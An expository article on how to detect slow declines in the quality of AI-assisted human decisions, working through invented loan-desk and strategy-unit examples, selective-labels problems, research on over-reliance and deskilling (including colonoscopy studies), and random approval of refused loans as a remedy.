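# Detecting Slow Decline in the Quality of AI-Assisted Decisions When the Alternatives Are Never Observed

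## What it means for decisions to get worse without anyone noticing

Banks, courts, hospitals and companies increasingly use artificial intelligence to help make decisions. In an AI-assisted decision, a person makes the final choice after seeing an AI system's analysis or advice, such as a risk score, a summary of the evidence or a draft recommendation. Over several years, the quality of these decisions may rise, hold steady or fall. If it falls slightly each quarter, the decline may not be noticeable on any given day. Such a change, spread over many decisions in steps too small to notice individually, is called drift. Drift is hard to detect because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different decision, or how the same person would have decided without the AI.

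The first of two invented workplaces is a bank's loan desk. Each quarter it decides 2,000 applications from small businesses and approves 1,200. Of those loans, 60 default. For every application, an AI system processes the accounts and bank statements and produces a short analysis with a recommendation to approve or refuse. A loan officer reads the analysis, looks through the file as far as time allows, and decides.

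The second is a strategy unit that writes 60 assessments a year for the leaders of a large organisation. Each assessment addresses a new question, such as whether to enter a particular country or whether a key supplier will survive a merger. The AI gathers sources and drafts the argument, an analyst revises the draft, and the leaders act on it. Unlike the loan desk, which gets a steady stream of comparable results, the strategy unit gets a few late results, each about something different. This limits what anyone can learn from them.

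### Good decisions and good outcomes

Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the decider could have known at the time. Over many decisions, one can measure it by the expected loss they cause. Let a default cost the bank 1 unit, and let the refusal of a sound loan cost ℓ units, with ℓ = 0.1. For an applicant with a 5% chance of default, approval has an expected loss of 0.05 and refusal one of 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the officer should approve. One in twenty such loans will still default, and the officer who approved them did nothing wrong. With a 15% chance of default the sums reverse: 0.15 for approval, 0.085 for refusal. An officer who approves that loan has decided badly and will, 85 times in 100, get away with it. (The break-even point is ℓ/(1 + ℓ), about 9%.)

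Decision analysts consider it elementary that a good decision can turn out badly. The decision theorist Ward Edwards called a decision "a bet". Most people let the outcome affect their judgment of the decision, as the psychologists Baron and Hershey showed in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). They gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each, from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although they were given the 8% figure both times.

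In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, so hidden information could not justify the effect of outcomes on ratings. They told 40 people how the rejected option would have turned out, and this also affected the ratings. On a scale from −30 to 30, taking a sure $200 over an 80% chance of $300 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

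The original study had only twenty students, but its finding has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked had said that outcomes should not count, whereas most people in the replication leaned towards counting them. Even among the 44 who said that outcomes should not count, those who read of a success gave higher ratings than those who read of a failure (1.71 against 0.96). A manager who reviews loan files already knowing which loans defaulted will probably judge the lending decisions by the defaults, and an instruction to ignore them seems unlikely to do much to prevent this.

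Baron and Hershey still allow outcomes two proper uses as evidence. If the reviewer has no other way to find out what the decision-maker knew, outcomes can hint at it, and over a series of similar decisions they show what the odds really were. The loan desk can use outcomes in the second way, since 60 defaults in 1,200 loans are informative about a quarter's approvals, but the strategy unit mostly cannot.

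### Why the AI's accuracy and its influence are the wrong things to watch

An organisation that cannot easily measure its decisions may instead score the AI's recommendations, wherever outcomes arrive, and log how often officers follow them. These two figures together do not determine decision quality. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) works through a case with ten recommendations, seven right and three wrong, and a person who follows seven of the ten. If she overrides the three wrong ones, all ten final decisions are correct. If she overrides three right ones instead, only four are. Someone who could not tell good advice from bad would average 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An officer's decisions could therefore fall from 100% to 58% correct over a few years while the AI's accuracy and the rate at which she follows it both stay at 70%.

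In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from her own. They split her shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it on the wrong cases. If the person and the AI are equally uninformed, every level of reliance leads to the same poor result, so nothing can be learned from the level alone. They therefore express both losses in payoffs.

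The concept of reliance hardly applies at the strategy unit, because the AI supplies a draft and the analyst usually hasn't formed a separate answer to compare it with.

### One application, two missing facts

Statisticians reason about unseen alternatives using potential outcomes, which are what would happen in each case under every available action, including those nobody took. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the main obstacle the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. No one can observe the results of two different treatments on the same unit.

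Three variables describe each loan decision. Z is 1 if the officer sees the AI's analysis and 0 if not. D is 1 if she refuses the application and 0 if she approves it. Y is 1 if an approved loan defaults. Brackets mark a "what if". D(1) is the decision she would make with the analysis, D(0) is the decision she would make without it, and Y(0) is whether the loan would default if she approved it (D = 0). This notation is standard in causal inference, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges setting bail.

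Suppose a bakery applies, the officer sees the AI's analysis, and she refuses. An all-knowing observer could complete this table:

| | Decision | Default if approved? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shown (Z = 1): what happened | D(1) = 1, refuse | Y(0) = 0, no | 0.1 |
| AI not shown (Z = 0): what did not | D(0) = 0, approve | Y(0) = 0, no | 0 |

The bank knows only that the officer refused the loan. It doesn't know whether the bakery would have repaid if approved, or whether the officer would have approved the loan without the AI, and these two counterfactuals are easy to confuse. If the bank learned only that the bakery would have repaid, it would know that the refusal was a mistake, but the officer might have made the same mistake without the AI. If it learned only that she would have approved the loan, it would know that the AI changed her mind, but not whether the change was for the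 better. If the bakery had been heading for default, the change would have saved the bank a whole unit. When the officer approves a loan, the bank eventually observes Y(0), but it never finds out what she would have decided without the AI's analysis.

Y(0) is the same in both rows because we assume that the AI's analysis can affect the loan only through the decision to approve or refuse. This assumption would fail if officers who saw the analysis also set different interest rates, since the rate can affect whether a business defaults.

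Over many applications, expected loss per application is

R = Pr(Y(0) = 1, D = 0) + ℓ × Pr(Y(0) = 0, D = 1).

The first term covers bad loans approved, and at the loan desk it is 60/2,000 = 0.03. The second covers sound loans refused. The bank cannot calculate the second term because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. This is known as the selective labels problem.

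### Worse than what?

Holland also stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. "Worse" needs the same completion, and at least four are available. Let the all-knowing observer add up the expected loss for one quarter in the loan desk's first year with the AI, and for another quarter two years later. In the first, the 60 defaults cost 60 units and 400 wrongly refused businesses cost 0.1 each, which makes 100. The rest of the figures are equally invented:

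| Expected loss per quarter | First year | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Officers with the AI | 100 | 110 |
| Same officers without the AI | 112 | 130 |
| AI alone | 108 | 104 |
| Best achievable | 84 | 80 |

The team's decisions are worse than they used to be, causing 10 more units of loss. But the team's advantage over the same officers working without the AI on the same date has grown from 12 units to 20. A manager could truthfully report that the AI's benefit has grown by two thirds, even though customers and shareholders are getting worse decisions. Part of that growth may come from deskilling, the loss of unaided skill through long use of the AI. Compared with the AI working alone, the officers used to reduce the loss by 8 units and now increase it by 6.

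Guo and colleagues take the best achievable result to be the expected result of a perfectly rational decider who sees the case, the person's own recommendation and the AI's, and chooses which of the two to follow. Researchers can compute this figure in an experiment, but a bank could only estimate it. The figure also changes when the AI improves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (February 2026) defines the value of a piece of information as the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could get from it. This value cannot be negative, because a decider can always ignore the information. But real people may misread it, so a better AI lowers the best achievable loss without necessarily lowering the actual loss. In the table, the gap between the two widens from 16 units to 30.

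The comparisons also require different assumptions. Comparing a team with its own past assumes that nothing else changed, which Holland classes as an untestable assumption and which a recession would violate. The comparison with and without the AI can instead rest on averages over many applications, provided that the bank assigns the AI to officers or cases at random. For the AI alone, recommendations exist for every application, but outcomes are missing wherever the AI favoured approval and the officer refused, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could derive only upper and lower limits for that comparison. Comparing a team with its own past is closest to what people usually mean by decline, but it is also the most exposed to changes in the outside world, so it should not be used alone.

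### Incidents and drift

Reporting systems for AI failures are suited to incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, defines an incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, property damage or a violation of rights. Its reporting form has 29 fields, including severity, type of harm, affected stakeholders and date of first known occurrence.

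If the loan desk's AI misplaced a decimal point in every applicant's revenue for one afternoon, and officers refused 30 healthy businesses, someone could fill in that form. The error would have a date and a list of victims, any of whom might complain. The rise from 100 to 110 units is harder to report. Spread over eight quarters, it averages 1.25 units a quarter, while chance alone typically moves the count of defaults by seven or eight, so no one can say which quarter it began in. The owner of the bakery has a refusal letter like those of 799 other applicants, and no way of knowing that the same officer would have approved the loan two years earlier. "Series of events" is probably broad enough to include drift, but people can only report drift once they notice it.

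AI systems that act on their own can also get worse without anyone noticing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures, classes 56 of 695 cases as accumulated drift in an AI agent's behaviour, which rarely shows in a single exchange. The low share doesn't show that drift is rare, because a collection of known cases can include only the drift that somebody caught. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes an automated decision system whose service indicators stayed normal while its output grew more generic and occasionally wrong. Detecting the problem required matching spikes in response time against business results held in a separate monitoring system.

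Decline is a hypothesis to test, and AI assistance may just as well improve decisions or leave their quality unchanged. In the trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge deciding on bail received a computed risk assessment in a randomly chosen share of hearings. Across 1,891 first-arrest cases, the judge agreed with the assessment's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when he or she received it, but the error rate did not change. Always following the recommendation would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, largely by requiring cash bail from people who would not have gone on to offend or miss court. These are interim results about a simple scoring formula over a single period, so they cannot settle what years of work with a far more capable AI would do. They do show that advice can change decisions without changing their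 quality, so a change in how officers decide is not by itself evidence of decline.

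## How AI assistance can lower decision quality gradually

The Dane County judge worked with a fixed scoring formula for a limited time. Over several years, the people who use an AI may change as well. A loan officer three years into the job may read files less closely than she used to, look up less information herself, or pass fewer doubtful cases to a senior colleague. She may also lose some of her ability to judge a set of accounts unaided. Researchers have studied all of these effects, but mostly over minutes or months, so the evidence that they exist is much stronger than the evidence that they build up.

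### Less checking as trust grows

Suppose the loan desk's AI makes a wrong recommendation in 10% of cases and the officers catch 60% of its errors. An error here means a recommendation that a careful reading of the file would overturn, which is different from a loan that happens to default. Suppose also, for now, that officers never overturn a correct recommendation. The share of cases in which an error gets through is then

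error rate × (1 − share caught) = 0.10 × 0.40 = 4%.

Later the AI improves, and its error rate falls from 10% to 5%. Because the officers now see mistakes less often, they check less carefully and catch 30% of them. Then the AI's error rate returns to 10%, perhaps because the supplier has changed the AI without notice.

| | AI errors per quarter | Share caught | Corrections per quarter | Errors that get through |
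|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 200 (10%) | 60% | 120 | 80 (4%) |
| AI improves, officers relax | 100 (5%) | 30% | 30 | 70 (3.5%) |
| AI slips back | 200 (10%) | 30% | 60 | 140 (7%) |

In the second row, final decisions are slightly better than before, and a report on them would rightly record an improvement. But the better AI hides a decline in the officers' checking, since they now catch only 30% of its errors, down from 60%. If they still caught 60%, only 2% of cases would go wrong, so the decline has removed three quarters of the possible gain. If they keep catching 30% and the AI's error rate rises above 5.7% (0.04/0.70), which is still below its original level, the desk will do worse than it did at the start.

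A manager who counts corrections would see them fall from 120 to 30 a quarter and might attribute the drop to the better AI, which could be correct. If the AI erred in 2.5% of cases and officers still caught 60% of the errors, they would also make 30 corrections a quarter, but only 20 errors would get through instead of 70.

The officers may have good reasons to check less. When the error rate halves, they have to read twice as many files to find each mistake, and they have other work to do. Automation researchers have long suggested that people check less as they come to trust a machine. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, attribute this idea to a 2010 review by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey.

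Some more direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes an experiment with recorded procedures in which viewers' eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance when the AI was marking the picture. People evidently look around less with AI assistance. But the experiment only compared viewing with and without the AI, so it can't show whether people look around less with each month of use. The 60% and 30% in the table are invented, and a bank would have to measure its own figures.

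### Less search for other information

Besides checking the AI's work, an officer can look for facts the AI never had, for example by phoning the applicant's largest customer. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a person who sees the AI's advice and then decides how much more to find out. She updates her beliefs correctly, gathers more information for as long as it is worth her time and effort, and then acts. The paper measures decision quality by the payoff of the final action. It leaves out the time and effort spent searching, which the decision-maker often bears privately and an outsider can seldom observe.

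Let μ stand for her belief before any advice, meaning the probabilities she gives to the possible states of the world. Let G(μ) be the expected payoff of her final action if she starts from μ and searches as much as suits her. Advice y arrives with probability α_y and moves her belief to μ_y. The advice therefore changes decision quality by

Σ α_y G(μ_y) − G(μ).

The new beliefs average out to the old one, so whether advice improves or worsens decisions on average depends on the shape of G. If G is convex, its average over any set of beliefs is at least as high as its value at the average belief, so no advice can make decisions worse on average. If G isn't convex, then from some starting belief, advice with only two possible messages can make them worse.

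Chen and colleagues prove that G is always convex when there are only two possible states. The loan desk as described so far has two, default and repayment, so advice can't harm the decisions of an officer who reasons this well, however much searching she gives up. This is no longer guaranteed when there is a third state, as when a bank recovers half its money after an ordinary default but nothing after a fraud.

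In their three-state example, a doctor's patient may be mildly ill (probability 0.3), have a condition that makes treatment dangerous (0.6), or be severely ill (0.1). Treatment has a payoff of 1, −3 and 3 in these cases, and no treatment has a payoff of 0. Without an AI, the doctor orders tests, and her treatment decisions have an average payoff of 0.364. Testing subtracts an average of 0.244 from this, which leaves her with 0.120. She then gets an AI that flags every severely ill patient and nobody else. She treats the flagged patients, which contributes 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to the average payoff. For each of the others, the odds are two to one that treatment would be dangerous. Testing them would no longer improve her decisions enough to justify it, so she stops testing and treats none of them. The mildly ill patients whom her tests used to find now go untreated. The average payoff of her decisions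 falls from 0.364 to 0.300, a loss of 17.6%, although the AI's advice was never wrong. Her own payoff rises from 0.120 to 0.300 because she no longer tests.

The same example can also produce a slow decline. Suppose the flag covers only a few patients at first, gives no reading for the rest, and covers more patients each quarter. When it covers a share q of patients, the average payoff is 0.364 − 0.064q, so every extension of a perfectly accurate tool makes decisions a little worse. Quality recovers only when the AI starts to supply full diagnoses, which would eventually bring the payoff to 0.6. Chen and colleagues prove that wherever harmful advice exists, there is a way for advice to become steadily more informative while decisions first get worse and then better.

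In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, information never has negative value, but the paper holds the person's other information fixed. The doctor gives up some of hers, so that result does not apply to her. She already trusts the AI exactly as much as she should, so training her to calibrate her trust would not help.

How much this matters in practice is unknown. The 17.6% loss depends on invented payoffs and a particular formula for the cost of searching. In another of the paper's examples, a triage problem with three high-stakes categories and one routine one, the loss is only 0.6%. If the mechanism does matter, the strategy unit looks more exposed than the loan desk because its questions have many possible answers. Someone who reads a fluent draft on whether a supplier will survive a merger could easily stop making the phone calls that would have turned up something else.

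### Less willingness to say "I don't know"

An officer who can't tell whether a business is sound can ask for more documents, and an analyst can write that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether having an AI answer available makes people less willing to withhold judgment. In five online experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately chose details that people seldom write about online, so the AI they used (Step 3.5 Flash) was nearly always wrong. If it had usually been right, following it would have been sensible, and they couldn't easily have told good delegation from blind deference.

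In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The last experiment is closest to the loan desk, because the AI's answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it. In that experiment, participants who had no money at stake declined to answer 35% of the questions without the AI and 1% with it.

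Accuracy also fell. Among participants with no money at stake, those without the AI got 27.5% of answers right, and those with it got 9.2%. So some participants must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In the third numbered study, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. With the AI available, paid participants declined 8% of questions, compared with 2% for unpaid participants, and consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Paid participants without the AI declined 41%. Going by the reported averages, paid participants lost about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and 36 cents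 with it. Because payment made people rely on the AI less and answer more accurately, Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the AI affects people's willingness to use their own judgment more than their capacity to use it.

A bank would not keep an AI that was nearly always wrong, and Marcoccia and colleagues point out that they haven't tested one that is usually right. With a good AI, correct answers would replace many of the "don't knows". The drop in "don't know" answers also happened immediately, in a single sitting. It would become drift only if exposure to the AI grew, for instance if the bank showed AI analysis on a few files, then on all of them, and later added a firm recommendation. A fall in the number of files that officers refer upward is therefore worth recording, but it could mean either better information or misplaced confidence.

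### Loss of unaided skill

An officer who checks the AI's advice too little can start checking more, provided she still knows how. Whether AI use erodes that ability is harder to determine, because researchers have to take the AI away to test it.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for three randomised experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had a GPT-5 assistant that had been given every solution. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

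That gap is probably too large, because the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with an AI could pass by copying. They kept 185 of 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of 163 in the control group. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with an unaided pretest instead. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of problems and the control group 77%. The AI group also skipped more problems (10% against 7%), but that difference could have been chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% of questions against the control group's 89%, and skipped 8% against 1%.

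How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mostly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have differed in other ways from those who asked for answers.

The control group had also just spent ten minutes practising fractions, so part of the difference is practice that the AI users missed. An officer with fifteen years of lending experience is in a different position. Participants had no money at stake and took the test immediately. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it accumulates with daily use.

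### The colonoscopy dispute

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021, and from then on switched it on or off according to the date. The study covered 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction and 648 in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

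The same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days when the AI was on. Anyone comparing those days with the days without AI would have concluded that it improved detection by 2.9 points. But assisted detection was 3.1 points lower than the doctors' own rate before AI was introduced, although that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the unassisted doctors may have been worse than they used to be. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials with detection rates of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. She considers the suggestion hard to support without knowing whether the unassisted doctors in each trial had used AI before.

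The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), argued that busier and more tired doctors might have found less for that reason alone. He also doubted that anyone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might simply have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the study has no figures for how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

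The later group contained more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, so the detection rate should, if anything, have risen. But the number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after), so the additional missed adenomas may have been mostly less dangerous ones. Budzyń and two co-authors later replied to several published letters, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) with the same title as the study. They wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

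A Japanese study found no loss of skill over a much longer period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half its examination rooms. The study compared 2,356 procedures with AI to 2,356 similar ones without. In the unassisted procedures, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better, and the others showed no significant change. The accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring but noted that the study team included developers of the AI system. Doctors could also have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to the AI, which could hide some loss of skill.

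In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, the Oxford researchers Henry and East (2026) pointed out that, in the same data, doctors had found significantly more invasive cancers when working without the AI. They suggested that the AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In the *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small (31 cancers without AI, 16 with it) and that doctors hardly need an AI to spot growths that averaged about 2 cm across. They thought it more likely that the two groups of patients had differed in some unmeasured way. The data can't rule out either explanation because patients weren't assigned to the AI at random. The exchange does show that a detection rate can hold steady while the errors that matter most become more common.

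The most useful study so far on whether AI use causes a lasting loss of skill is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026). In it, 13 Norwegian doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, for 5,013 procedures between 2021 and 2025. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rates in the three phases were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Three of them had a lower rate in the last phase than in the first, and three had a higher one. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the last was not significantly better than the first after the analysis adjusted for how many procedures each doctor had contributed to each phase.

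This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The study ran for more than three years, but the average procedure in these doctors' final phase took place only about a year after they joined.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Polish one because the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had given it up completely. The loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a drop in effort better than a loss of ability. Budzyń and colleagues supposed that the Polish doctors had become less motivated and less focused, and Marcoccia and colleagues found that even small payments brought some effort back. An organisation can probably restore effort much faster than skill. But the loan desk's officers are like the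 Polish doctors, since they never stop using the AI for long.

Even three years of evidence from colonoscopy is a poor guide to a decade of lending or strategy work. Doctors spot a growth on a screen in seconds and the laboratory soon confirms what it was, while loan officers and analysts weigh documents and may wait years to learn whether they were right, if they ever do. None of these studies followed people doing that kind of work, so the evidence justifies watching for a loss of skill but gives little idea of how large it would be.

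### Does lost skill matter if the AI is better?

A loss of unaided skill may be no more worrying than people's loss of practice at long division. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer to call this "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus more on others, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel lining. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to maintain the human skills needed when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

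The masking example partly supports them. While the AI errs in 5% of cases, the relaxed officers get 3.5% wrong, which is better than the original 4%. Suppose the AI's error rate returns to 10% in a share p of quarters. The long-run average is then 3.5% + 3.5% × p, which stays below 4% if p is less than one seventh. A bank that expected one bad quarter in ten would still average fewer errors than when it started.

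But the bank could also have had the better AI and officers who still catch 60% of its errors. Compared with them, officers who relax let through 30 more errors a quarter, and the cost of those errors depends on how likely the businesses are to default. Approving a business with a 15% chance of default costs 0.065 units more than refusing it, so 30 such errors cost about 2 units, too little to pay for much extra reading. At a 50% chance of default, each error would cost 0.45 units and all 30 would cost 13.5, more than the whole decline from 100 to 110 in the earlier table.

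A bolder version of the argument is that the AI should decide alone. Relaxed officers reduce the errors from 5% to 3.5% only if they never overturn a correct recommendation. If they overturn 2% of the correct ones, they add errors in 1.9% of all cases. The total is then 5.4%, and the bank would do better without them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a theoretical reason to expect something like this. People tend to treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know, and so count the same evidence twice. If they keep doing this as the AI improves, the AI alone eventually makes better decisions than the person does with its help.

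All of these calculations assume that the bank knows how often the AI errs. In practice it learns this largely from the officers' corrections, so when officers lose skill, the bank also becomes less able to notice problems. Suppose the AI's error rate gradually rises from 5% to 10% while the share of errors that officers catch falls from 30% to 15%. Officers make 30 corrections a quarter throughout, so the log looks stable, but the number of errors they miss rises from 70 a quarter to 170. If the AI decided alone, there would be no corrections, and the bank would have to wait for borrowers to default before it could notice a problem.

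## Outcomes that are never seen, and ways to recover some of them

When a borrower defaults, the bank gets evidence about its lending that doesn't depend on how carefully its officers check the AI. But it gets this evidence only for the loans it made, and often a year or more later. An organisation should therefore sort its decisions by which outcomes it will ever observe before it chooses how to monitor them.

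### Sorting decisions by what anyone will observe

For each kind of decision, the organisation needs to know whether it will learn the outcome whichever way it decides, how long that will take, and whether the decision can change the outcome. The two invented workplaces include examples of most of these possibilities.

| | Loan desk | Strategy unit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal hides the outcome | Whether a refused bakery would have repaid | How sales would have gone in a country the organisation stayed out of |
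| The outcome arrives late | A default in the second year of a loan | Whether a supplier is still trading three years after a merger |
| The decision changes the outcome | A refused business closes because it couldn't borrow | A supplier fails because the organisation, warned that it might, took its orders elsewhere |
| The outcome never becomes clear | Rare, since borrowers either repay or don't | Whether a reorganisation worked better than leaving things alone |

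One decision can belong in several rows. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) studies a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. If a worker screens a report out, the data do not show what an investigation would have led to. For reports screened in, the outcome is whether the authorities remove the child from home within 730 days. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) adds that the social worker's visit may itself make the child safer.

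An outcome can sometimes be observed even after a refusal. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) studies an automated system that trades crypto tokens. When the system rejects a token, its price keeps moving and anyone can record it, whereas a refused borrower has no repayment record on the loan she never received. Some of the strategy unit's questions also have outcomes that stay visible. Whatever the leaders decide, the unit can see whether the supplier survives its merger, so it should record the outcome even when nobody acted on the assessment. The paper still distinguishes the path a token's price took from the path it would have taken if the system had bought the token, and the unit should make the same distinction for the supplier.

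*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) makes a related distinction between outcomes that exist but stay hidden and outcomes that exist only if the case is accepted. An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, and a later test could find out which. But if a bank never makes a loan, there is no repayment record to recover, and no test can show how the business would have handled the loan.

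Outcomes are easiest to misread when the decision itself changes them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models decision rules that hide some outcomes and change others, with lending as one example. If the refused bakery closes a year later, the bank may take this as proof that the refusal was right, although the bakery may have closed because it didn't get the loan. Similarly, if the desk starts phoning borrowers whom the AI flags as risky, defaults may fall because of the calls even though the approvals have not improved. Control charts can correct for the effect of the calls if the bank has recorded who got one.

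### Fewer defaults, worse decisions

The selective labels problem can make a decline look like an improvement. In a new version of the loan desk example, the AI's analyses become slightly more cautious in tone over two years. By the end, the officers refuse 300 more applicants each quarter than in the first year, 280 of whom would have repaid.

| | First year | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 1,200 | 900 |
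| Defaults | 60 | 40 |
| Default rate | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Sound businesses refused (hidden) | 400 | 680 |
| Total loss (hidden) | 60 + 40 = 100 | 40 + 68 = 108 |

The bank saves 20 units by avoiding 20 defaults but loses 28 by turning away 280 sound businesses at 0.1 units each, so its total loss rises by 8 units. The manager can see only the first three rows, and so will report that credit quality has improved.

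The 300 extra applicants who were refused would have defaulted at a rate of 6.7% (20/300). That is above the desk's average of 5.0%, so turning them away lowers the default rate. But it is below the break-even point of about 9%, so refusing them loses money overall. Refusing any group whose default rate lies between those two figures has the same effect. If the officers went back to their old standard, the default rate would rise from 4.4% to 5.0%, and the manager might reprimand them even though their decisions had improved.

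The problem also arises outside lending. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general difficulty that the data for judging a decision system come from that same system. Some organisations make this worse by guessing the missing outcomes. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, warns against recording that a candidate who was never interviewed would have failed the interview, and recommends marking the outcome as missing. A bank that counted every refusal as an avoided default would score its refusals of the 280 sound businesses as successes.

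### Approving some refusals at random

The most direct remedy is to lend to a few of the businesses that the officers refused and see which ones repay. Choosing these businesses at random makes them representative of the rest.

If the desk approved 5% of its 1,100 refusals, it would make 55 extra loans a quarter. About 62% of the refused businesses are sound, and a sample of 55 would estimate that share with a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38/55), or about 6.5 percentage points. The 95% margin is roughly 13 points either way. Across all 1,100 refusals, that is 141 businesses, or 14 units of loss, which is too wide to detect a rise of 8 units. The bank would also lose 21 units on the 21 or so loans that defaulted and save 3.4 on the other 34, for a net cost of about 18 units a quarter, roughly twice what the decline itself costs.

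Most of that expense comes from hopeless applications, which the bank has little need to learn more about. It would do better to sample mainly from borderline refusals. If the officers could identify the 300 and the bank approved 60 of them at random, 4 would default and 56 would repay, leaving the bank 1.6 units better off than if it had refused all 60. If such businesses instead defaulted 15% of the time, the sample would cost about 4 units. One quarter's estimate of the default rate would still be imprecise, at 6.7% give or take 6 points. The bank would need about 420 such loans, which would take seven quarters to make, for a typical estimate to fall two standard errors below the break-even rate, and it would then have to wait for the last of them to mature.

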